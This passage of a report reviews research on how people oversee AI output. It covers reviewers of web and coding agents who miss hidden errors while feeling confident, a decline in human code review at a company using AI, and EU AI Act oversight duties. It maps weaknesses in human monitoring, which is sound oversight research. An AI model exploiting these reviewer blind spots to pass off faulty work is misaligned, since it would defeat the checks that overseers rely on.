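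Accountability has one practical advantage over the bonuses in *When Thinking Pays Off*. A company can pay those bonuses only for tasks whose right answers it knows, whereas people may take more care just because they expect to explain some of their decisions. But they have to believe they will be asked, and Uber's operators in Tempe had little reason to think a manager would review their recordings. None of these experiments compared accountability with a bonus, so it is unclear which works better.

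Pay may work best when people also have to consider how their peers would respond. *When Thinking Pays Off* cites an experiment in which online workers answered more accurately under this combination than when they were only paid. According to the same review, performance pay improves quality only in tasks where extra effort makes a difference. Extra effort may not have made a difference for the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment.

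### Reviewing the work of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as browsing websites or editing code, and someone then has to judge whether it did what they wanted. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this kind of checking, with 12 people in each. The experiments used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and displays a running record of its actions.

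In the first study, employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at once. The agent got 1 of 9 finished attempts wrong when putting a pizza in a shopping basket, 5 of 10 when listing recipes, and 10 of 12 when comparing the prices of aquarium tickets. Participants found the log of the agent's actions long and repetitive. One of them relied on it and believed that the agent had added three items to the basket, although the browser showed only two.

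The second study tested three shorter ways to present the agent's work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its steps and the most with a list of the task's requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A summary of the process can therefore reassure people without helping them notice an error in one step.

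For the third study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These figures are imprecise because the study had only 12 participants, but they suggest that a company could save time with such an interface and wrongly conclude from its reviewers' confidence that their accuracy had improved too.

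In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Many checked the AI's work less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the AI had done well before. One person watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. Some chose to check less, and one of them called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realised only afterwards that they had checked less, for example when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

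The researchers then gave 36 people six programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote correct code for two tasks. For two others, its code failed an automatic check that pointed out the error. For the remaining two, the code passed the check but contained a hidden error, and the instructions warned that passing did not guarantee the code was correct.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on these tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error. Programmers who were advanced in the programming language fixed 57 per cent of the hidden errors, while beginners fixed 17 per cent. People who often used AI agents did no better than others.

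The success rate rose from 28 per cent in the first three tasks to 51 per cent in the last three. Feedback on their earlier work may have made participants more careful, but they had also had more practice, and the experiment had no group without feedback. The effect of a visible failure seems to have faded quickly. Participants fixed half of the hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If these small numbers are reliable, a company that uses planted tests to keep people alert would need to use them often.

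Employers would find it hard to recognise good checking by watching people work. Participants who fixed a hidden error spent 62 per cent of the time not typing, presumably because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed one. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the two groups. Software that rewarded reviewers for visible activity might therefore penalise the best ones, although cameras can show when a safety driver looks at a phone.

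### Work design theory

Grunde-McLaughlin's interface changed only what reviewers saw. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked what would make reviewers want to do the job well. They held workshops with four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science. The experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer, and then designed an interface that would have helped them.

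Many participants tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the kinds of answer the AI was likely to mark wrongly. They wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for, understand how the AI reached its decisions, contribute meaningfully, and discuss the work with colleagues.

Faas and colleagues compared these wishes with the SMART model, which summarises decades of research on what makes work satisfying. According to the model, people are more motivated when work has five qualities:

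- It is stimulating, with varied tasks and problems to solve.
- It allows mastery, because people know what their role is and get feedback on how well they do it.
- It gives them autonomy over how and when they work.
- It connects them with other people.
- Its demands are tolerable.

The theory also explains why people might care about checking when nobody pays them for each error they find. Learning that a correction helped a student gives them a reason to look for the next mistake, but people who only approve correct answers may come to see the job as pointless. The theory also suggests that lighter work is not always better, because it may offer less variety.

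However, the workshops did not measure whether a better-designed job helps people find more errors. The Swedish shuttle operators had varied work, frequent breaks and a supportive employer, and still often failed to look where they should. Faas and colleagues describe a framework by Sterz and colleagues in which an effective overseer needs motivation, the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, and control over their own behaviour, which fatigue can weaken. Pay acts mainly on motivation, while role design can affect all four.

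Employers control how much time pressure reviewers face. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 485 people solved puzzles with an AI assistant. Half had a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit reduced accuracy, but people relied heavily on the AI whether or not they had one. More time might therefore help reviewers only if they use it to check the AI's recommendations.

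Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long-term use of AI also erodes the skills people need to oversee it. They recommend training overseers to recognise fatigue, rotating them between tasks, and giving them work that preserves their expertise, but they do not test these measures. The results for beginners and advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* give some reason to take the concern about skills seriously.

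### Twice the output with fewer human reviews

The experiments suggest that people miss many of an AI's errors, but He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found no wave of faulty work at a software company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They analysed 196,212 proposed code changes by 802 developers. Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the share that developers later reversed stayed flat.

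Over the same period, the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Because the company's total number of changes also tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. People left written comments on 21 per cent of changes, down from 39 per cent. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, and reviewers handled most of the increase by approving changes without comment.

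The company had set a target for the number of completed changes but apparently not for the quality of reviews. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, people then put less effort into reviewing. But the reviewers may also have judged correctly that many changes no longer needed a person's attention, especially after an AI had checked them. The share of reversals stayed stable, which fits that explanation.

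Reversals are a crude measure of quality, though, because developers reverse a change when they notice a serious fault soon enough. The figure therefore excludes errors that nobody has found and code that will be hard to maintain. The number of reversals per developer also rose, although more slowly than output. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they cannot rule out slower damage. The company was unusually well placed to use AI because it had many recent projects and no limits on spending for AI tools.

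The decline in human comments extends beyond this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46 per cent for other changes. Reviewers also wrote less about code with no trace of AI, so the quality of the AI's work was probably not the only cause. A heavier workload could explain the decline, but so could undetected use of AI.

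### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require companies to appoint people to oversee AI systems it classes as high-risk, and it specifies some of what those people need. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, education, credit decisions and law enforcement. The duties would therefore apply to an AI that screens job applicants or marks exams, but not to ordinary software development.

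Article 14 mainly covers system design. The system's developer must make it possible for overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. For most uses of AI to identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

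Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article does not define that support, but it could reasonably include enough time to check each case, which the experts in the marking workshop did not have. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. The requirement for authority should help to avoid this.

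Neither article mentions pay, contract status, session length or breaks. An employer could comply by using well-trained agency workers on the minimum wage, as long as they had enough authority and support. It could also pay them for each case they approved, even though that would discourage them from looking for errors.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives a date of 2 August 2028. A more general duty to support staff in learning about AI already applies. It also covers others who operate AI systems on a company's behalf, which would include contractors.
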